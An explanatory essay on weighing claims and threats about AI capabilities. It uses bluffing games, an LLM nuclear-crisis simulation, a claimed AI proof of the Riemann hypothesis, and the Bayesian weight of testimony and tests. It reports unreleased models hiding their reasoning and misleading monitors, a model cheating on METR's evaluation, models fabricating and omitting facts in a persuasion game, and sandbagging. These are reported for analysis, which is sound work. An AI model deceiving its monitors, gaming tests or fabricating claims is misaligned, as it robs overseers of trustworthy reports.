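In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), willingness to use nuclear weapons seems to have mattered more than capability. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in simulated crises. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models. Payne reports that it had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear strength, but that its opponents believed it wouldn't use its weapons. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was much more willing to use them and won six of eight. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may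 not explain the whole change.

### How often a weak threatener bluffs

Suppose a gang tells an electricity company that it has an AI system that can break into the company's control network, and demands $25 million to leave the network alone. An attack would cost the company $100 million. The gang is strong if it is able and willing to attack, and weak otherwise. A strong gang always makes the threat, and a weak one bluffs with probability *b*.

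Paying costs the company *D* = 25. Refusing costs it *L* = 100 if the gang is strong and nothing if the gang is weak. The company is indifferent between paying and refusing at the probability *q* that the gang is strong for which *qL* = *D*, so *q* = *D*/*L*, or 25%.

Now suppose that the prior probability *p* that a gang is strong is 10%. If every weak gang bluffed, a threat would tell the company nothing. The company would stay at 10% and refuse, so bluffing would be pointless. If no weak gang bluffed, a threat would prove strength and the company would always pay, so every weak gang would want to bluff. In equilibrium, weak gangs therefore bluff just often enough to leave the company indifferent, which means that the posterior after a threat must equal *q*:

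$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}=q\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}$$

With a prior of 10%, *b* is (0.1 × 0.75)/(0.9 × 0.25), or 1/3. Strong gangs are then three times as likely to threaten as weak ones, so a threat raises the probability that a gang is strong from 10% to 25%. With a prior of 20%, *b* is 3/4 and the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, so a threat again brings the probability to 25%.

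| Prior probability that the gang is strong | Weak gangs that bluff | Likelihood ratio of a threat | Probability after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 33 | 25% |
| 5% | 16% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 10% | 33% | 3 | 25% |
| 20% | 75% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 1 | 40% |

If the company's prior that the gang is strong is above 25%, the company would pay even if it learned nothing from the threat. Every weak gang therefore bluffs, so the threat is no evidence that the gang is strong.

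An evaluator who assumes the likelihood ratio of a threat is fixed will misjudge threats. Suppose the company calculated a ratio of 3 when 10% of gangs were strong, then learns that better AI models have raised the share to 20%. Multiplying the new prior odds of 0.25 by 3 gives a 43% probability that a gang making a threat is strong. The company would conclude that refusing costs $43 million on average, so it would pay every time. Once gangs noticed this, all the weak ones would bluff, and the true probability would be 20%. The company would then be paying $25 million to avoid an average loss of $20 million.

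The table also shows a limit to Goldstein's suggestion that bluffing has more effect when AI capabilities are uncertain. Raising the prior from 5% to 20% makes bluffs nearly five times as common among weak gangs, but each threat is less persuasive. Bluffing is reliably profitable only when the target is worried enough to pay without further evidence.

### How often the target pays

For a weak gang to be willing to bluff only some of the time, bluffing must be worth exactly as much as staying silent. Suppose a weak gang gains *G* = 25 if the company pays and loses *C* = 15 if the company refuses, because a failed bluff brings in the police. If the company pays with probability *r*, the gang is indifferent when *rG* = (1 − *r*)*C*, so

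$$r=\frac{C}{G+C}=\frac{15}{40}=37.5\%$$

A harsher penalty doesn't make weak gangs bluff less often in this game. The company pays more often as the penalty rises, which cancels out the deterrent. If *C* rises to 75, for example, the company pays 75% of the time. A penalty worked in the earlier example of developers publishing false claims because the benefit of being believed stayed the same.

Some attacks still happen. Out of 1,000 gangs at a prior of 10%, all 100 strong ones and 300 of the weak ones make threats. The company refuses 250 of the 400 threats, and about 62 of the refusals lead to an attack. In each of those cases, both sides would have preferred a payment to the attack. But the company couldn't tell these gangs from the bluffers, and if it had paid everyone, every weak gang would have made a threat. These attacks are the kind of failure Fearon describes.

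### Relaxing the assumptions

The game fixes the demand at $25 million, but a real gang can choose it. At a 10% prior, refusing costs the company an average of $10 million per threat, so it would always pay a demand of $9 million. Both kinds of gang do better with the smaller demand, and all the weak ones would then bluff. A modest demand is therefore not a sign that the threat is serious.

Weak gangs may also make threats sincerely. A gang may believe, based on its AI system's output, that the system can break into the network. Looking for signs of dishonesty won't help the company identify gangs that are mistaken in this way. If 40% of weak gangs are, the likelihood ratio of a threat can't exceed 2.5, however rare deliberate bluffing is. With a prior of 5%, a threat then raises the probability that the gang can break in to at most 12%. The company should refuse every time, which leaves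 deliberate bluffers with no reason to try.

A strong gang may stay silent, perhaps to keep the chance of a surprise attack. If only a share *s* of strong gangs make threats, the likelihood ratio is *s*/*b*, and the equilibrium value of *b* is its earlier value multiplied by *s*. If *s* is 50% and the prior is 20%, weak gangs bluff 37.5% of the time, and after a threat the company still puts the chance that the gang is strong at 25%. After silence, that chance is now 17%, whereas it was zero when all strong gangs made threats.

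If the prior probability that the gang is strong is 30%, a threat lowers it to 25%, because about 64% of weak gangs bluff but only 50% of strong gangs make threats. An evaluator should consider whether someone who had the capability would announce it, since they may have good reason not to, as Japan did in 1904.

A strong gang could also prove its ability, for example by leaving a harmless file on a restricted server. If every strong gang could do this easily, the company could dismiss any threat that came without proof. But a demonstration may destroy the ability it proves, because a company that discovers how the gang got in can close the hole. Suppose half of the strong gangs can demonstrate safely and do so. With a prior of 20%, 20 of every 100 gangs are strong. Ten of those demonstrate, which leaves 10 strong gangs among the other 90. The probability that a gang is strong therefore falls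 to 11% if it doesn't demonstrate, and a threat then raises it to 25%. The company gains because only 37.5% of weak gangs bluff, half as many as when no gang could demonstrate.

### Threats in simulated crises

On each turn of Payne's simulation, each model announced an intended action and chose the action it would actually take. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games, Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"). On the turn after a threat, the opponent de-escalated in 77 cases (27%) and held steady or escalated in the other 208.

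The 27% figure is a poor estimate of how often threats succeed because it mostly reflects how opponents treated one model. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34 threats and was more likely to escalate after a warning, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 29%. That is about ten successes, too few to show whether following through made its threats more effective. However, Payne found that opponents took Claude's threats more seriously in their private reasoning.

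When the models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. They never chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which started with symbolic gestures. The rules encouraged this, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory. Opponents may also have de-escalated on some turns without being threatened, so the effect of a threat is the difference between 27% and the de-escalation rate on turns without a threat.

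Using a nuclear weapon seems to have worked even less well than making a threat. Payne puts the share of opponents that de-escalated after tactical nuclear use at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

A history of bluffing can mislead an evaluator, as it did in one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 faced a crisis that threatened its regime's survival, with a 20-turn limit. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional operation. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's actions repeatedly failed to match its words and predicted another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had good evidence that GPT-5.2 bluffed on ordinary turns, but much weaker evidence about what it would do when it was about to lose everything.

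Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, they reached nuclear use by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. That is only one game, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were also highly credible, but the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. A more cautious conclusion is that a credible threat doesn't always make a model back down.

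Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. The simulation is good evidence that language models can bluff and misread each other's bluffs, but weak evidence about how often either would happen in a real dispute.

### Refusing a threat that one believes

Even a target that believes a threat may have reason to refuse, since gangs make threats because companies pay. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the gang is strong, paying $25 million looks better than an expected loss of $40 million. But if the company could bind itself never to pay, weak gangs would have no reason to bluff, and strong gangs would have no reason to threaten unless they wanted to attack anyway.

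Some strong gangs might go ahead regardless, because they haven't heard of the policy, don't believe it or want to make an example of the company. Let *u* be the share that do. The policy then costs the company *upL* on average for each gang it faces. Without the policy, and with a prior above *q*, every gang makes a threat and the company pays *D* each time. The policy is therefore cheaper if

$$u<\frac{D}{pL}=\frac{q}{p}$$

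At a prior of 40%, refusing is better if *u*, the share of strong gangs that would attack anyway, is below 62.5%. Even if the company were certain that every gang was strong, refusing would be better as long as *u* was below 25%. When the prior is below 25%, always refusing does at least as well on average as the bluffing equilibrium. At a 10% prior, for example, the company loses an average of $10 million per gang in that equilibrium, and $10 million times *u* if it always refuses.

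A company can be 90% sure that a threat is real and still have good reason to refuse to give in. It shouldn't lower its estimate to feel better about refusing, because it needs an honest figure to decide how much to spend on backups and defences.

When deterrence fails, a company that follows this policy loses $100 million instead of paying $25 million. If the threatened loss were $10 billion, refusing a gang that was certainly strong would be worthwhile only if *u* were below 0.25%, and nobody could estimate *u* that precisely. A policy of refusal makes most sense for threats that are common and survivable.

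The policy also has to be believable. Once a credible threat arrives, paying is cheaper than refusing, and the policy won't deter a gang that expects the company to give in. A law against paying would be more convincing than a statement from the directors, who could change their minds.

A threatener can make commitments too. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, considers AI agents that can bind themselves to a strategy and prove it to each other. If one agent commits to taking at least 50% of a resource and the other to taking 70%, they can't agree, and each is left with its fallback, which may be conflict. An agent can reduce this risk with a conditional commitment, such as demanding everything if the other agent would provably give in and accepting half otherwise. But the post assumes that no one has private information, so its agents always know whether a threat is a bluff.

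*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to limit the damage from threats without refusing every one. In its example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob's AI agent negotiates for him, and he has told it to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Preventing this is the agent's surrogate goal. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

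In the electricity example with a 10% prior, a surrogate goal could cut the company's average loss per gang from $10 million to $3.75 million if every gang switched to the harmless threat. The company would still pay 37.5% of the time, but refusals would no longer lead to real attacks. At a 40% prior, the surrogate goal would save nothing, because the agent would pay every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios. Simply describing the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. So did a procedure with three separate steps, in which the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest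 side effects on the model's other behavior.

A threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal, or it will stick to the harmful threat. Even if it does believe this, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat. But a threatener that doesn't know about the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals, and might carry out the harmful threat.

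## Weighing outside evidence for and against the claim

An evaluator usually has more than the claimant's word. Others may be able to inspect something the system made, a third party may have run a few tests, or employees may have talked to a reporter. The absence of expected evidence can also be informative. The evaluator has to estimate a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence. The most common mistakes are applying evidence to the wrong part of a claim and counting one observation several times.

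### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. He released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He thought a written version would be unreadable, since the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

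The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file. Two tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

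The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands it so far, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Before paying its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

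Several checkers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that versions of Lean's core checker exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Suppose each of three checkers has a 1% chance of accepting a false proof. (All figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. But if there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw that would fool every checker, such as a misstated hypothesis, adding checkers cannot bring the risk below 0.1%. Confirming that the theorem is stated correctly would then help more than running a fourth checker.

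Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a news report in which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, before the communities had finished checking it. If one in a thousand people who announce a proof of the hypothesis really has one, reaching 98% takes a likelihood ratio of about 49,000. Praise from colleagues could never be evidence that strong, but releasing code that anyone can compile might be, because a false proof would almost certainly fail within days.

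### What the proof shows about Claude

A correct proof shows that the theorem is true, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because the proof doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Claude may have only turned a human argument into code, it may have supplied decisive ideas under an expert's direction, or it may have been able to find the proof without an expert.

According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end.

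Alpöge's praise for Claude is weak evidence, since he works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before. His admission that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out is stronger evidence, because it opened him to criticism. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof he didn't fully understand. The admission is also what one would expect if the ideas weren't his, because a mathematician who had found those steps could explain them. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline read as if "written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

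The work produced 17 million lines of proof in six weeks, or about 400,000 a day, so a machine must have written nearly all of them. But the length does little to show that the model devised the argument itself, because a model that merely translated someone else's argument would also produce a lot of code.

The table shows how an evaluator might update on the correct proof, and then on the fact that a specialist chose the approach.

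| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of such a proof by November | After the proof | After learning that an expert chose the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only wrote up a human argument | 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude supplied decisive ideas but needed an expert | 40% | 5% | 66% | 85% |
| Claude could have done it with no expert | 10% | 10% | 33% | 13% |

The last column assumes that an expert would have chosen the approach only 30% of the time if Claude hadn't needed one, since Anthropic would then have had good reason to show the model working alone. The proof nearly rules out the first hypothesis but does little to separate the other two, and the probability that Claude needed no expert rises only slightly. *Transformation* also judges that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared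 the guide and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

The 0.1% in the first row can't be zero, because people may be able to prove the hypothesis without AI. On the same day, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of a different proof, which he had worked on without AI for almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps.

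It is also unclear which model produced the claimed proof. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* mentions an unreleased Claude, but in connection with a lesser result from August. IBTimes Australia noted that Alpöge's announcement didn't name a version. Outsiders can test the model on other problems if it is available to customers, but not if it is internal.

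The proof also doesn't show that Claude is equally good at other kinds of work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. One reason it may not is that a model working in Lean can keep trying until the checker accepts its code, while most jobs have no such checker. The proof is still good evidence that AI is progressing faster in mathematics than people expected. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year.

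### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three within a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts, some for flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

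The three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts (0.4%) don't establish the error rate, because few people have read most of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traced all three to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. An evaluator should therefore count the 372 families of related results rather than individual manuscripts, and expect errors to come in clusters. The same article reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

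The release leaves little doubt that OpenAI's model can solve some open problems, but we can't tell how often it succeeds. OpenAI has said that the model failed on thousands of others, which it hasn't published. If there were 3,000 failures, the success rate would be 372 out of 3,372, or 11%. We also don't know the success rate behind the ten results that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection". The company said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

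Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the October questions itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. If the mathematicians are right, humans probably contributed less to the results, which supports the claim that the model works alone. But a model that chooses its own questions can pick ones it is more likely to answer correctly, so its success rate would be a poor guide to how well it does on questions that people choose.

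Lean also can't detect a borrowed argument. In 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to Erdős problems, and correct Lean versions of them would have passed every check. A human has to compare a proof with the literature to detect borrowing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes one OpenAI result that experts have analyzed in this way, unlike most recent AI proofs.

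### How many witnesses are two dozen insiders?

Testimony from employees is much harder to check than a proof. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models more powerful than any on sale. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources said the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control in testing.

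Suppose that each source's testimony, taken alone, is twice as likely if the claim about loss of control is true as if it is false. Twenty-four independent witnesses would give a likelihood ratio of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. But colleagues read the same test reports and discuss them with each other, so some of them may be passing on one observation. A standard result for equally correlated, normally distributed signals shows how much this matters. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two witnesses when the truth is held fixed, *n* witnesses are worth

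$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between witnesses | Independent witnesses that 24 are worth | Likelihood ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 17 million | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 155 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 35% |

If the correlation between people's reports is *ρ*, their combined testimony counts for no more than 1/*ρ* independent witnesses, however many people speak. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand insiders would count for less than two strangers who had each seen separate evidence.

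The number of sources also depends partly on how reporters work, since they look for people with something to say. Suppose the two companies have 5,000 employees who know about the internal models. Perhaps 2% of them, or 100 people, would be alarmed even if the models were under control, and perhaps 20%, or 1,000 people, would be alarmed if they weren't. A determined reporter could find two dozen alarmed employees in either case, so Axios finding that many has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and what the sources saw is more informative than their number.

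An evaluator should ask which of the people giving testimony watched a test or read its logs, and whether they are describing the same incident. Reports from single engineers at different companies, about different models on different dates, would be better evidence than reports from a dozen people on one team. Some testimony is about future models. One researcher told Axios that if companies keep trying to make models much smarter than people, the models will be able to trick us. Someone could believe this forecast whether or not any current model has tricked anyone.

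Anonymity makes the ratio harder to judge. It protects people who might otherwise lose their jobs for telling the truth, but it also lets them exaggerate without consequences.

### Evidence that never appeared

If a claim is true, further evidence for it would often have appeared by now. Let *d* be the chance that this evidence would have appeared if the claim is true, and *f* the chance if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for its absence is then (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

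If a released version of Claude can prove major conjectures when an ordinary graduate student directs it, as claimed, there might be only a 2% chance that some student would announce a success within a week of the Riemann proof. A week of silence then has a ratio of 0.98 and hardly matters. Within a year the chance might be 80%, so a year of silence would have a ratio of 0.2. Both ratios assume that a false claim would produce no successes. For an internal model that no student can use, the chance of an outside success, *d*, is zero however long we wait, so the absence of one is no evidence at all.

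We can treat missing denials the same way. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI responded to Axios by saying that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Neither company, as quoted, disputes that models had misled their monitors. If companies would leave a true report of this kind undisputed 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. It shouldn't be much higher, because a press office may avoid discussing internal tests regardless of the results, and a news article may leave out part of a reply.

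### Ten failures in a row

Outside tests can also count against a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model can break into a certain kind of network in 30% of attempts. A testing company with limited access makes ten attempts, and all fail. If the claim is true and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If the model can't do the task at all, ten failures are certain. The evidence is therefore about 35 to 1 against the claim, enough to lower its probability from 50% to below 3%.

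That assumes that the testers used the model properly. They may have had a weaker set of tools than the developer, or too little time to find a prompt that works. If there is a 40% chance that the elicitation was so poor that even a capable model would have failed every time, the probability of ten failures when the claim is true becomes

$$0.4+0.6\times0.028=0.417$$

The evidence is now only 2.4 to 1 against the claim, which lowers a 50% probability to 29%. Further failures under the same conditions add little, because they don't reduce the 40% chance of poor elicitation. Even a thousand failures would give at most 2.5 to 1. If the chance of poor elicitation were cut to 10%, the original ten failures would be about 8 to 1 against the claim.

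Testers can estimate that chance with a control, by checking whether their prompts and tools bring out a similar ability in a model known to have it. They could also have the developer's engineers prepare the set-up, then run the test without them present. If a model fails even with its developer's best prompt, poor elicitation is a much less convincing explanation.

The attempts may not be independent either. "30% of attempts" could mean that the model always gets into 30% of networks and never into the rest. Ten failures against a single network would then be 70% likely even if the claim is true, so the evidence against it would be only 1.4 to 1. One failure on each of ten different networks would still give the full 35 to 1.

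The likelihood ratio also depends on the claimed success rate. If the claim is that a model succeeds 1% of the time, ten failures in ten attempts are 90% likely even if the claim is true, so they are almost no evidence against it. A 1% success rate may still be too high if the ability is dangerous.

### When testers can't agree on what counts as success

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how an outside evaluator's result can depend on a scoring rule. Before the release, METR had access to the model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. But Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated.

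| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of 3.6 months mentioned earlier, that is more than 16 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

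Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as asked, which is what most customers want to know. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have managed the task honestly if cheating hadn't been easier. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

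Suppose someone claims that the model has a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a work week. An evaluator could make the claim look false by quoting only the 11.3-hour reading, or true by quoting only the 71-hour one. The likelihood ratio for the whole result is close to 1, since a model on either side of 40 hours could plausibly have produced all three readings. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research work, and could not fully automate AI research. An evaluator can give these broader judgments some weight without trusting any of the three numbers.

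### Where to spend a limited number of checks

An evaluator who can verify only part of a claim should start with the part whose result could change a decision. In the October browser example, the announcement raised the probability that the model could work without a specialist to 27%. Suppose emergency defences would cost a software company $2 million, and doing nothing would cost it $10 million if the claim were true. The defences are worth buying at any probability above 20%, so the company buys them at 27%.

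A perfect audit of how much the researchers helped would have a 73% chance of showing that the claim is false and saving the $2 million, so it is worth up to $1.46 million. If the company is already 99% sure that the flaws are real, checking them would be worth only $20,000, because there is a 1% chance that the answer would change its plans. Evaluators may be tempted to begin with the flaws because they are much easier to check.

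Claimants can adapt to the checks, too. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk, in which one language model tries to persuade another. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message about them. Half of the facts are verifiable, but the receiver has only two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. The receiver then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out, and loses points for each check and each error. The sender loses points for each explicit claim and takes a heavy penalty if a reliable check contradicts it.

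Five models each played both sender and receiver. Kimi-K2-Thinking did well as a sender in the small version by fabricating facts that could be checked and exaggerating those that couldn't. This worked less well in the large version, where receivers caught it more often. Sampling could explain part of the difference. If two of six checkable claims are false and the receiver checks three at random, it has an 80% chance of catching at least one. If four of twelve are false and it checks six, the chance is 97%.

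Grok-4.1-Fast fabricated about as much, but receivers caught it far less often. Mahmud and colleagues suggest it was more selective in what it left out. Finding no problems in the facts a claimant expects an evaluator to check is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in a random selection of facts.

The way the sender misled the receiver depended on what the receiver could verify. Mahmud and colleagues reran the game between a Grok sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver under two other sets of rules. With no checks and no cost for making claims, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender mentioned, fabrication mostly disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under that rule and least accurate when it could check nothing. An evaluator who becomes able to verify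 statements should therefore shift some effort from looking for lies to looking for omissions.

Receivers also made the opposite mistake of doubting true claims. GPT-5-mini did this noticeably more often than the other two strong receivers, which made its estimates slightly worse. Grok judged the facts best but lost points by checking too much. When Mahmud and colleagues capped its budget and told it how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of fact, its checking costs in the large version fell by nearly 19% with no loss of accuracy.

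These were inexpensive models playing a game with known rules, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a dispute between a developer and a regulator. The shift from lying to omission probably will, because it follows from the incentives, and disclosure models also predict it.

### Proof without access

Three methods can help a developer prove something about a model without handing it over, but each establishes something narrower than the capability claim.

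A hash commitment fixes a document in time. The developer runs a file through a function that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Anyone who later gets the file can repeat the calculation and confirm that it matches. Changing a single letter would give a different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. (If the secret is short enough to guess, the developer has to add random characters to it first.)

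Commitments could have clarified a dispute in September over work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced a result on the same day that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted related work. The two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If both sides had committed to their drafts each week, everyone could now see what each side had written by which date, although not where the ideas came from. However, a developer could commit to twenty predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so commitments are convincing only if the evaluator knows how many were made.

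In an observed test, an outsider chooses the tasks and watches the developer run the model. This protects well against selective reporting and answers prepared in advance. The observer may still not know whether the model being run is the one the claim is about, or whether a person or a second system is helping out of view.

Secure hardware can let an outsider confirm that the same model gave every answer without seeing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of which program ran, on what input, and with what output. If the program includes a hash of the weights, the signed statement also shows which model ran. The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a failure on a signed test could still come from poor elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

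| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | That its contents are true, who or what wrote it, and how many other files the developer committed to |
| Observed test | The set-up in the room produced these answers to the outsider's tasks | Which model was running, and whether it had hidden help |
| Secure hardware | A particular model produced a particular output from a particular input | That the task was a fair test, and that a better set-up wouldn't have done better |

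Together, these tools could test whether Claude needs a mathematician's help. Anthropic would publish a hash of the model's weights, and outsiders would then pick 20 problems that are still open, since the Riemann proof is now public and a model could have learned it. The chip would record every input, so an observer could see whether anyone had given the model a hint. Lean would check the model's proofs. If the model solved six of the 20 alone, that would be far stronger evidence of unaided ability than the Riemann proof. If it solved none, the evaluator would have to re-examine how good the elicitation was.

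## Recognising when likelihoods do not stay fixed

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as the earlier examples did with test results, is a shortcut. For two pieces of evidence, the full form of Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid\neg H,E_1)}$$

The last fraction is the ratio for the second piece of evidence given the first. An evaluator can safely replace it with the second piece's ratio on its own only if the two pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the first doesn't help predict the second. The shortcut also assumes that the source still behaves as it did when someone estimated the ratios, and that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

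We have already seen how correlation shrinks the testimony of two dozen insiders. A similar problem arises when a single source speaks more than once. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.)

### A source that may know nothing

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analysed scientific instruments that may or may not work, and a simple version of their model suits a developer just as well. A reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts it with probability *a*, whatever the truth. If *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, *n* assertions of the claim have a likelihood ratio of

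$$\frac{r+(1-r)\,a^n}{(1-r)\,a^n}$$

Let *r* and *a* both be 0.5. One assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. Two assertions together have a ratio of 0.625/0.125, which is 5 rather than 3 × 3 = 9, because the main worry, that the source knows nothing, applies to both.

| Number of reports | Each from a different source | One source, which guesses afresh each time if unreliable | One source repeating itself |
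|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,025 | 3 |

A developer that makes the same claim in a blog post, an interview and a call with investors belongs in the last column. Even the middle column gives too much weight to a source that likes to impress. If an unreliable source asserts the claim 90% of the time, one report has a ratio of 2.1 and ten reports have a ratio of only 3.9.

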